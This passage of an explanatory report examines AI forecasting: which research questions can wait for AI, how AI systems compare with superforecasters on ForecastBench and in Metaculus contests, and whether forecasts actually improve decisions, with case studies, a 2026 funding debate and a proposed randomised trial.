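But people also did a lot of the research that the panel rated low. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in 2022, and the AI Futures Project now updates its timelines several times a year. The panel's doubts about tournaments seem more justified now that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress by so much. Its low rating for research on the implications of timelines is harder to defend if there is a serious chance that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, because more decisions would then depend on the date.

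The problem of validating forecasts is only partly solved. Forecasters can now compare many short-run predictions with results, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues also wanted to know whether near-term results can show which long-range forecasts to believe. They recommended following forecasts for five to ten years, preferably with superforecasters. A study begun in 2020 would have had its first five-year results in 2025. Astral Codex Ten calls a single study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot" in the evidence about long-range forecasting, and that study tested people, not AI systems.

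The question ranked second for importance also remains open. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that the real challenge may now be how to use accurate forecasts.

### Questions that can wait for AI

AI systems could eventually answer many research questions much more cheaply than people can. Some researchers who study AI strategy argue that people should therefore concentrate on questions whose answers they need before that happens. Their rough guess is that AI will multiply the world's capacity for strategic research by 100 in about five years, though it could take from 1.5 to 15 years.

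They would postpone work on how to divide up distant galaxies, for example, or on laws for living alongside superintelligent AI. They would keep studying which abilities will arrive first, which checks on political power will stop working, and which early choices will be irreversible. These questions may have lower stakes than the postponed ones, but people will have to act on the answers sooner.

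Most questions shouldn't be dropped completely on these grounds, because nobody can be sure the help will arrive in time. If there is a 50% chance that AI will make today's work on a question redundant, the work keeps about half its value. If the chance is 90%, it keeps about a tenth. Suppose one answer would be worth 0.4 points to the foundation, with a 70% chance that AI will supply it in time, and another would be worth 0.2 points, with a 10% chance. Research on them now is worth 0.12 and 0.18 points respectively, so the foundation should start with the question whose answer is worth less.

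The same reasoning can guide a whole research budget. If doubling the work done on a question halves the value of the next unit of work, a question with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much effort as an equally important question that AI will not answer. At 90%, it should still get a tenth as much.

Advocates of waiting reply that the chance of timely help could easily exceed 90% for some questions. They point out that people living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. However, AI may become good at engineering well before philosophy, or the companies that own the best systems may not let outsiders use them. A good answer can also come too late if governments need years to accept it.

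Waiting is even riskier for work that takes more than thinking. An AI system might quickly design a programme to detect new pathogens, but people would still have to build laboratories and train staff. Some early research also improves the research that AI does later, for instance by showing what a good answer would look like. A researcher who chooses to work on a question that could wait should assume that AI help will never arrive, because her work matters most then.

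### Questions that AI can already forecast

An organisation doesn't have to wait for AI to answer ordinary short-run forecasting questions. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices or conflict data, and market questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

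ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. The benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty because the people and the AI systems answered different questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier analysis, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, found that superforecasters led AI by 0.017 points, about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

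The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison depends on an extrapolation that grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the result, objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and had rarely updated their predictions. It says teams consistently beat individuals and updating is essential to how superforecasters work.

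A more serious problem is that AI systems can see market prices for some of the questions. According to Good Judgment, the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that, as of 11 August, none of the forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price on these questions, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that copied the price would therefore do about as well as the best entrants, but it would not help the foundation, whose most important questions probably have no market price.

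Contests with live human competitors avoid the problem of an old baseline. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, with other AI systems in second and fifth place. Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, gives the most recent results. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), compared with 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

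An organisation can therefore ask an AI system whether a bill will pass this year, and pay people for a second opinion only if the decision is important enough. It should be more careful with conditional forecasts, causal forecasts, forecasts of AI progress and long-range forecasts, which are the kinds the foundation most needs. Astral Codex Ten discussed these four kinds of question with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute.

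The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test causal forecasts. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, then compare the results with an AI system's forecast of the effect. A game is much simpler than the world, but the experiment may show whether AI can distinguish the effect of a policy from the circumstances in which people adopt it.

AI and human forecasters have both underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. According to the institute's experts, telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the forecaster just raises its estimates for every question about AI without really working out the consequences.

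AI systems may also need help choosing the questions. In Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, a reviewer criticised questions that several systems had written about a war. Claude proposed a 50% threshold for changes in sanctions without explaining how to measure sanctions. Grok often wrote questions that nobody could settle until long after the fighting had ended. These examples come from a company that sells human expertise, and newer models may do better. A board can still check whether its own questions use undefined measures or would be settled too late.

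### A procedure for the foundation

The foundation can use expert ratings to shorten its list and then calculate the value of information for the questions that remain:

1. Ask the board which choices it faces and when it must make them. Collect questions from the board and from forecasters, and check the wording with both.
2. Have board members rate each question's importance to those choices, and have forecasters rate how feasible it would be to answer in time. Show everyone the spread of ratings and let them revise their own.
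3. Keep the questions that rank near the top under any reasonable way of combining the ratings. Add one or two on which the raters disagreed sharply, in case a minority has seen something the others missed.
4. Give ordinary short-run forecasts to an AI system. For each remaining question, estimate the chance that AI or another research group will answer it before the deadline.
5. For the leading three to five, write down the possible answers, how likely each is and which plan the foundation would choose after learning it. Drop any question whose answers all lead to the same plan.
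6. Multiply the value of each answer by the chance that nobody else will supply it in time, subtract the cost of the research, and pay for the best question if the result is positive.

An AI forecaster can supply some of the probabilities in the fifth step with little effort. People should check its estimates of how each answer would change the chance of early arrival, because those are conditional forecasts.

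The last step might look like this for three questions from the foundation's list, using invented importance ratings and chances. The values allow for delay and failure where they apply. Spending 1% of the budget on a study means giving up about 0.07 points of results.

| Question | Importance rating | Value of the answer | Chance nobody else answers in time | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
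| When do experts expect transformative AI? | 4.6 | 0 | 50% | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Is AI speeding up AI research threefold at any company? | 4.4 | 0.21 | 5% | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| Which of the two forecasting sources is right? | 4.1 | 0.36 | 90% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The survey of dates has the highest rating, but its results would not change the foundation's plan. An answer to the question about the speed-up could change the plan, but METR will probably publish one anyway. So the foundation should pay for the study of its two sources, although the raters rated it lowest of the three.

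## Evidence on whether forecasts improve decisions

When the foundation chose to pay for a study of its two forecasting sources, it assumed that the board would act on the answer. The study costs 0.15 points and is worth about 0.32 if that assumption holds. The foundation should not pay for the study if there is less than a 46% chance that the board will act on an answer favouring the other plan. A funder of forecasting research therefore needs to know how often people act on forecasts as well as how accurate the forecasts are.

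### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that forecasting works could mean any of four things:

- Forecasts are accurate, or at least more accurate than whatever people would otherwise have relied on.
- Decision makers see them.
- Decision makers choose differently because of them.
- The new choices turn out better than the old ones would have.

Support for one of these claims may be weak evidence for the others. Suppose a good forecast raises the foundation's probability of early arrival from 25% to 40%, and the board switches to the three-year plan. Suppose also that the board has underrated what slow work achieves after an early arrival, and the true score is 7 instead of 4. The fifteen-year plan is then worth 7.6 and the three-year plan 7.0, so switching leaves the foundation worse off, even though the forecast was accurate and the board saw it and acted on it.

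Most forecasting research has been about accuracy. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its launch, it described the early experiments as a proof of concept and said that forecasting had yet to realise its potential for informing decisions.

### Evidence from outside AI

The broadest evidence is about planning in general. In *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, George, Walker and Monster (2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. Organisations that planned more performed moderately better, especially when the planning was formal and when performance was measured by whether the organisation reached its goals. But well-run organisations may have more time and staff for planning, which would produce the same correlation. Strategic planning also includes much besides forecasting, such as setting goals and assigning responsibility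 for them.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, rated how well companies' methods for spotting change matched their needs in 2008, then looked at the companies' results in 2015. The best-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than average, and their market value had grown 200% more. Profits in 2015 can't have paid for foresight in 2008. However, a company with good managers in 2008 would probably have had both good foresight then and good results later, so this evidence is correlational too.

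Prediction markets inside companies give stronger evidence, but only about accuracy. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets' mean squared error was up to 25% lower than that of the companies' own experts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also said that businesses had been slow to use such markets to make decisions.

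Researchers need an experiment to separate the effect of a method from the effect of the kind of organisation that adopts it. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports one with management students. Scenario planning improved the study's measure of decision quality and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same option is described as a gain or as a loss. This is evidence that the method can change how people decide, but the students had no budgets or careers at stake, and nobody could see how their decisions would have turned out.

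In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how policymakers respond to evaluations of development programmes. The policymakers gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected than to worse ones, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. The experiments did not test responses to forecasts, but a board could easily make the same mistakes with them. Members who hope that AI will arrive late may respond too weakly to a forecast that it will arrive early. Members may also treat a pooled estimate of 25% as more certain than it is.

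*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, a survey experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, gave different groups of Americans forecasts that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing jobs to automation but hardly changed their support for retraining or a universal basic income. This is a reason to doubt that an early date alone will persuade people to act, as advocates who use forecasts to create urgency hope. But reading one short text is a weak test, and a survey respondent has much less reason than a minister to work out what the date implies.

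### 80,000 Hours' change of strategy

The clearest public case of an organisation changing its plans because of AI timelines is 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025), published on 20 March 2025, announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, while keeping its existing material on other subjects online. The organisation thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030. It defined AGI as a system that performs at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This definition is much less demanding than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

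*80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a forum post written soon after this change, reports that roughly 80% of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI. Its author thought the change might be justified but was wary of how little say others had.

80,000 Hours gave the forecast as a reason for its change in strategy, which is better evidence than an outsider's guess. But it also gave two other reasons, the size of the risks and how little work is done to reduce them, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the organisation would have made the same change if the median had been ten years later. The exact date does not seem to have mattered much, because the forum version says "by 2030" and the website version, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), says "within the next decade", yet both describe the same strategy. An organisation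 could reasonably treat the two dates alike if its probability of early arrival was well above its break-even point.

Published forecasts may have helped 80,000 Hours explain its decision more than they influenced it. A reader objected to the announcement's use of a Metaculus question about AGI, because a system could meet the question's criteria without being able to do work that takes days or weeks. 80,000 Hours agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said it had included the forecast mainly to show how much its own and other people's expectations had changed.

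It is harder to tell whether the change did any good. 80,000 Hours could count the readers who moved into work on AI risk, but it would also have to estimate what those readers achieved, how many would have moved anyway, and what they and other readers would have done in other fields. Another reader suggested that it commit to returning to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. That commitment would have made it easier to judge later whether the forecast behind the strategy was right.

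### The tournament behind a call for better benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk had a documented influence on Open Philanthropy, a funder. On 10 November 2023, Cotra (2023) announced in *Two New Requests for Proposals* that Open Philanthropy would fund new benchmarks for AI agents, meaning language models that take actions with tools such as a web browser, to measure how close they were to doing consequential real-world work. Open Philanthropy expected to give each project between $300,000 and $3 million, and had made $25 million in grants by the time it closed the call in July 2024.

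In the call, Open Philanthropy cites the tournament as an example of how little the existing benchmarks could do to resolve disagreements about AI risk. Participants broadly agreed on how quickly AI would improve on those benchmarks but still disagreed about the risks, so seeing scores rise as expected would not change either side's mind. Open Philanthropy also cites early results from the follow-up project with sceptics and concerned experts as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic benchmarks could change minds.

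Six weeks earlier, Open Philanthropy had announced a separate $75,000 prize for the institute's write-up of the tournament (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The foundation offered the prize because it wanted challenges to the views behind its AI grants. The prize shows that decision makers had read the work, but not that they changed those views.

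The call is stronger evidence of a changed decision because Open Philanthropy cited the tournament when it committed the money. But the funder also gave several other reasons, including GPT-4's surprising progress and many researchers' complaints about existing benchmarks. It might have made the same call a few months later without the tournament.

The forecasts did not have to be accurate to have this influence, because the funder was interested in where the participants agreed and disagreed. The tournament's superforecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and a government that used the same forecasts to decide how soon to prepare for advanced AI could have been badly misled.

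Open Philanthropy described the outcome it wanted, which makes the call easier to evaluate than most grants. It wanted high scores by agents on the new benchmarks to make sceptics more open to the idea that AI could soon automate important professions or pose catastrophic risks, and low scores to make worried experts less worried for the time being. An evaluator could show the results to both kinds of expert and measure whether their forecasts moved closer together. The evaluator would also have to consider whether better benchmarks help companies build dangerous systems sooner, a risk that Open Philanthropy acknowledged but thought smaller than the benefits.

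### The 2026 dispute over funding

Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, argues that cases like these are far too few for the money spent. He estimates that donors connected with effective altruism have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, and he sees hardly any cases where a forecast demonstrably improved a decision about something those donors care about. By contrast, he credits a charity that distributes bednets with saving about 200,000 lives. He would gain status if people thought forecasting useful, since he was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold for about a year and has also made money on real-money markets.

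Abramovitch thinks people in the field started with a tool they liked and looked for problems to solve with it, when they should have started with a problem and asked which tool would help. He also argues that if forecasts were very useful, most of the money would go to teams that answer important questions, whereas funders have mostly paid for platforms and software. He thinks it made sense to try a few speculative grants, but that funders who make such grants also have to stop making the ones that don't work.

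His total is a rough sum of figures from the main funder's grant spreadsheets. He had listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, as receiving millions. It replied that it had never received that much and that most of its income came from clients, and he promised to correct the error. Another reader reported that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund alone granted $15.9 million in 2025. The exact sum matters little to his argument, because a funder that had spent a tenth as much should still want to see results.

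The fund had already closed when he published. Coefficient Giving said in a 25 February update to its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools that it was winding the fund down. It says that the fund has been inactive since 30 March, but that it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for transformative AI. The closure therefore does not clearly mean that the foundation judged forecasting a failure. One reader welcomed the closure because forecasting proposals would now presumably have to meet the same standards as other grants in those funds.

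Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive and a co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote the longest reply. He has an obvious interest in the matter, which he disclosed, and Abramovitch puts the institute's grants in the tens of millions of dollars. Rosenberg gave these examples of its influence:

| Who used the forecasts | What Rosenberg reports | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
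| AI companies setting policies on dangerous capabilities | The institute's work affected important decisions | Very little, because the details are confidential |
| US national security officials | Senior officials took an interest in how soon AI would match the best human forecasters | Very little, for the same reason |
| Coefficient Giving | Commissioned research informed grants, and the tournament partly inspired the benchmark call | The call cites the tournament |
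| Agencies such as the US Congressional Budget Office | Presentations and continuing conversations | Few details |
| Writers of major reports, such as the *International AI Safety Report* | They cite the institute's research | The citations |

Most of this is evidence that influential people have seen the forecasts. Rosenberg also claims that some of them changed their decisions, and the benchmark call supports him in one case. None of the public evidence shows that a decision turned out better. Confidentiality could plausibly explain some of the gaps, since an AI company may not want to reveal how it judges the risk of biological weapons. The institute shares its case studies privately with its funders, who can assess them, but other donors cannot.

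Forecasts could also make decisions worse. One critic pointed out that superforecasters in the tournament had put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 1%, which he considered absurdly low, and he suspected that their advice had made company policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. This partly answers the objection, but both groups could still be wrong.

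Rosenberg conceded that he has been underwhelmed by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities, and that he still finds it hard to match conditional forecasts of policies to what decision makers need. Forecasting research has had far less impact than he had long hoped, and he is uncertain whether it will have enough in future. He is more optimistic about AI forecasters, which he thinks could soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster and could work from a client's confidential documents.

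He also argued that Abramovitch had chosen the wrong comparison, and that forecasting research resembles the work of think tanks or of organisations that publish data for everyone to use, whose benefits are widely spread and hard to trace. Governments and foundations spend many billions of dollars on AI policy, so he thinks it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on better forecasts. It would be reasonable if forecasts improved the rest of the spending even slightly, but Abramovitch disputes that they do.

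Eva Vivalt, the co-author of the policymaker experiments, suggested estimating the benefit. She works unpaid on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, so she is not neutral either. She was confident that she and others in the field could name organisations that are interested in forecasts and together spend more than $100 billion a year, but she expected most of them to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1% more effective, the gain would be $10 million a year, less than Coefficient's fund granted in 2025. If they made it 10% more effective, the gain would be $100 million. Abramovitch distrusts calculations that multiply a small percentage by a large number. Vivalt replied that she had meant the share of an organisation's funding that forecasts inform, which somebody could track.

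Vivalt also described a use of forecasts that is easier to evaluate. Economists deciding how many participants an experiment needs can ask other researchers to forecast the size of the effect. If the effect is likely to be half as large as the economists had assumed, they need about four times as many participants, so a useful forecast can keep them from running an experiment too small to detect it. Vivalt wrote that she knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts change decisions, but that she was working on one.

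Others thought the argument lumped together very different kinds of work. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which has made many forecasting grants, saw little value in paying for slightly better calibration, because he knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 65% than to one of 63%. He was more positive about helping institutions adopt forecasting. When he investigated a grant for an international security think tank, almost everyone he spoke to valued the process of forecasting more than the forecasts, because it made people ask useful questions and state their disagreements. He also thought it was too early to know whether the spending had worked.

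The organiser of an essay competition, who helped create Manifold, gave Abramovitch's essay a prize for its clarity and the debate it started, but disagreed with its position (*Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, 2026). Another winning essay described what investors are paying for. Simile, which simulates how groups of people will behave and sells the simulations as help with decisions, raised $100 million in February 2026, and one client used it to plan shelf layouts in nine thousand shops. Mantic, which sells probabilities, raised $4 million over a similar period. This suggests that buyers prefer help with decisions to probabilities, although investors can be wrong about whether either product improves customers' decisions.

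A vivid forecast could also make later decisions worse. Abramovitch expects some of the predictions in *AI 2027* to fail so badly that people who warn about AI lose credibility. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, shares this worry but is unsure how serious it is. He guesses that if a major event arrived in 2030 instead of 2027, many readers would still give the group some credit.

### Why organisations ignore accurate forecasts

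People who sell forecasting to organisations say that inaccuracy seldom stops clients from using it. The founder of Cultivate Labs has run internal prediction markets for 20 years, and his clients include more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. He says that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers did not use the results, never because the predictions weren't accurate enough. He has seen organisations ignore very accurate forecasts of late product launches and budget overruns because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

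He has a commercial reason to blame his clients' culture rather than his product, and departing clients may not have told him everything. But his account is useful evidence that better accuracy won't change decisions by itself. He now includes forecasts in a broader analysis that describes a few plausible futures and the decisions each would require. He says this makes a forecast harder to ignore quietly, but he doesn't claim that it removes the political problem. He also wants research on leaders who agree in advance how a forecast will change what they do, as the foundation's board does when it sets a trigger point.

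In government, a forecast may never reach the person who decides. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* (2026), by the executive director of the Swift Centre, draws on his time as a senior policy adviser at the British Treasury. He writes that if an official puts a raw percentage into advice for a minister, the minister's private office or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. He worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so a precise answer to a question they haven't asked doesn't help them.

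He thinks the main benefit of using probabilities is that they expose disagreements. Two people who both call an event "likely" may find their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, and they can then ask why. This could improve the discussion even if the final forecast were no better than an ordinary guess. Like the founder of Cultivate Labs, he has an interest in promoting this practice, since his organisation runs workshops of this kind. He says funders preferred research and platforms to such work. At one point the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials wanted his workshops, but he could not find the money to provide them.

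He adds that organisations in the effective altruism movement, which champions forecasting, also struggle to use it in their own decisions. But Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often predict the results of their grants and check the predictions later, and GiveWell, which recommends charities, has compared its reasoning with that of outside forecasters. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series* reports that GiveWell chose five contributors to share a $3,500 prize after evaluating their comments, and that it uses the forecasts and comments to check the rationale for its grants. This is a cheap way for a funder to find weak points in its reasoning, and GiveWell could make it more informative by recording which grants it changes as a result.

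### A feasible trial

Some defenders of forecasting think it is unfair to demand a case where one forecast changed one decision, since a forecast may be one of many influences on a choice. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it doesn't require tracing the cause of any single decision. If people are randomly assigned to see a forecast or not, and those who see it decide differently on average, the forecast is the likely reason.

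The trial could recruit teams at foundations, companies and government agencies that regularly make choices affected by AI. Suitable choices would include whether to reserve extra computing power for next year, or whether to build a benchmark that AI might master before it is finished. Each team would follow the same steps:

1. The team writes down its options, its payoffs and its provisional choice, and how confident it is.
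2. A coordinator randomly decides which teams will see a forecast. All teams get a briefing with the same background evidence, so that any difference is due to the forecast and not to extra reading.
3. The team makes its final choice and records its reasons.
4. When the event has happened or failed to happen, the coordinator looks up the score of the chosen option in the team's own payoff table.

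The last step makes it possible to score the choices a team rejected as well as those it made. It doesn't test whether the payoffs were right, so independent reviewers who don't know which teams saw the forecast should also judge a sample of the results.

The trial could test the Swift Centre's claim at the same time. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would estimate the probabilities themselves and discuss their differences before making a final choice. This gives four groups:

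| | No outside forecast | Outside forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No estimates of their own | Briefing only | Briefing and forecast |
| Own estimates and discussion | Briefing and discussion | Briefing, discussion and forecast |

If discussion helps as much as the outside forecast does, an organisation may be better off paying for someone to run the discussion.

To see how large the trial must be, let p₁ be the share of decisions with some result in the teams without a forecast, and p₂ the share in the teams with one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each side of the comparison needs about this many decisions:

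n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose 10% of teams would change their provisional choice without a forecast, and 25% would with one. Suppose also that when the forecast causes a change, the new choice is 20 percentage points more likely to turn out well. The forecast then raises the share of choices that turn out well by only 3 percentage points (0.15 × 20), because most teams make the same choice with or without it.

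| What the trial looks for | Without forecast | With forecast | Decisions needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams change their provisional choice | 10% | 25% | About 195 |
| Choices turn out well | 50% | 53% | About 8,700 |
| Choices turn out well, where the forecast favours a different option | 50% | 60% | About 770 |

A trial of moderate size could therefore show whether forecasts change decisions, but detecting better outcomes across all decisions would take about 45 times as many decisions. The last row suggests a way to reduce this number. Before assigning the groups, the coordinator compares the forecast with each team's break-even probability and includes only decisions where the comparison calls for a change of plan. If half of the teams then switch because of the forecast, the average result improves by 10 points, and the trial needs 770 decisions. The coordinator would have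 to discard many others to find them, and the results would apply only to cases like these.

Decisions by the same team also tend to be similar, so each one adds less information. With ten decisions per team and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the trial needs 1.9 times as many decisions as it would if they were independent. Testing whether teams change their choices would then take about 370 decisions from 38 teams. No single foundation has that many teams, but a group of funders and agencies might, especially if they spread the trial over two years.

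The forecasts would have to be private so that teams not meant to see them could not look them up. Organisations might object to withholding useful information, so the coordinator could give every team the forecast once its decision was final. The trial should exclude decisions that carry a serious risk to life.

Since the results must arrive within a year or two, the trial would use short-run questions about AI. It could show whether officials act on a forecast of next year's progress, but they might treat a forecast of transformative AI in 2038 differently. The foundation can collect some evidence on how its own board responds to long-range forecasts. Before the board sees the study of its two sources, it should record its provisional plan, the result that would make it switch, and how likely it thinks it is to follow through. If the study favours source A and the board keeps the fifteen-year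 plan anyway, it should assume a much lower chance of acting on the results when it decides whether to buy the next study.
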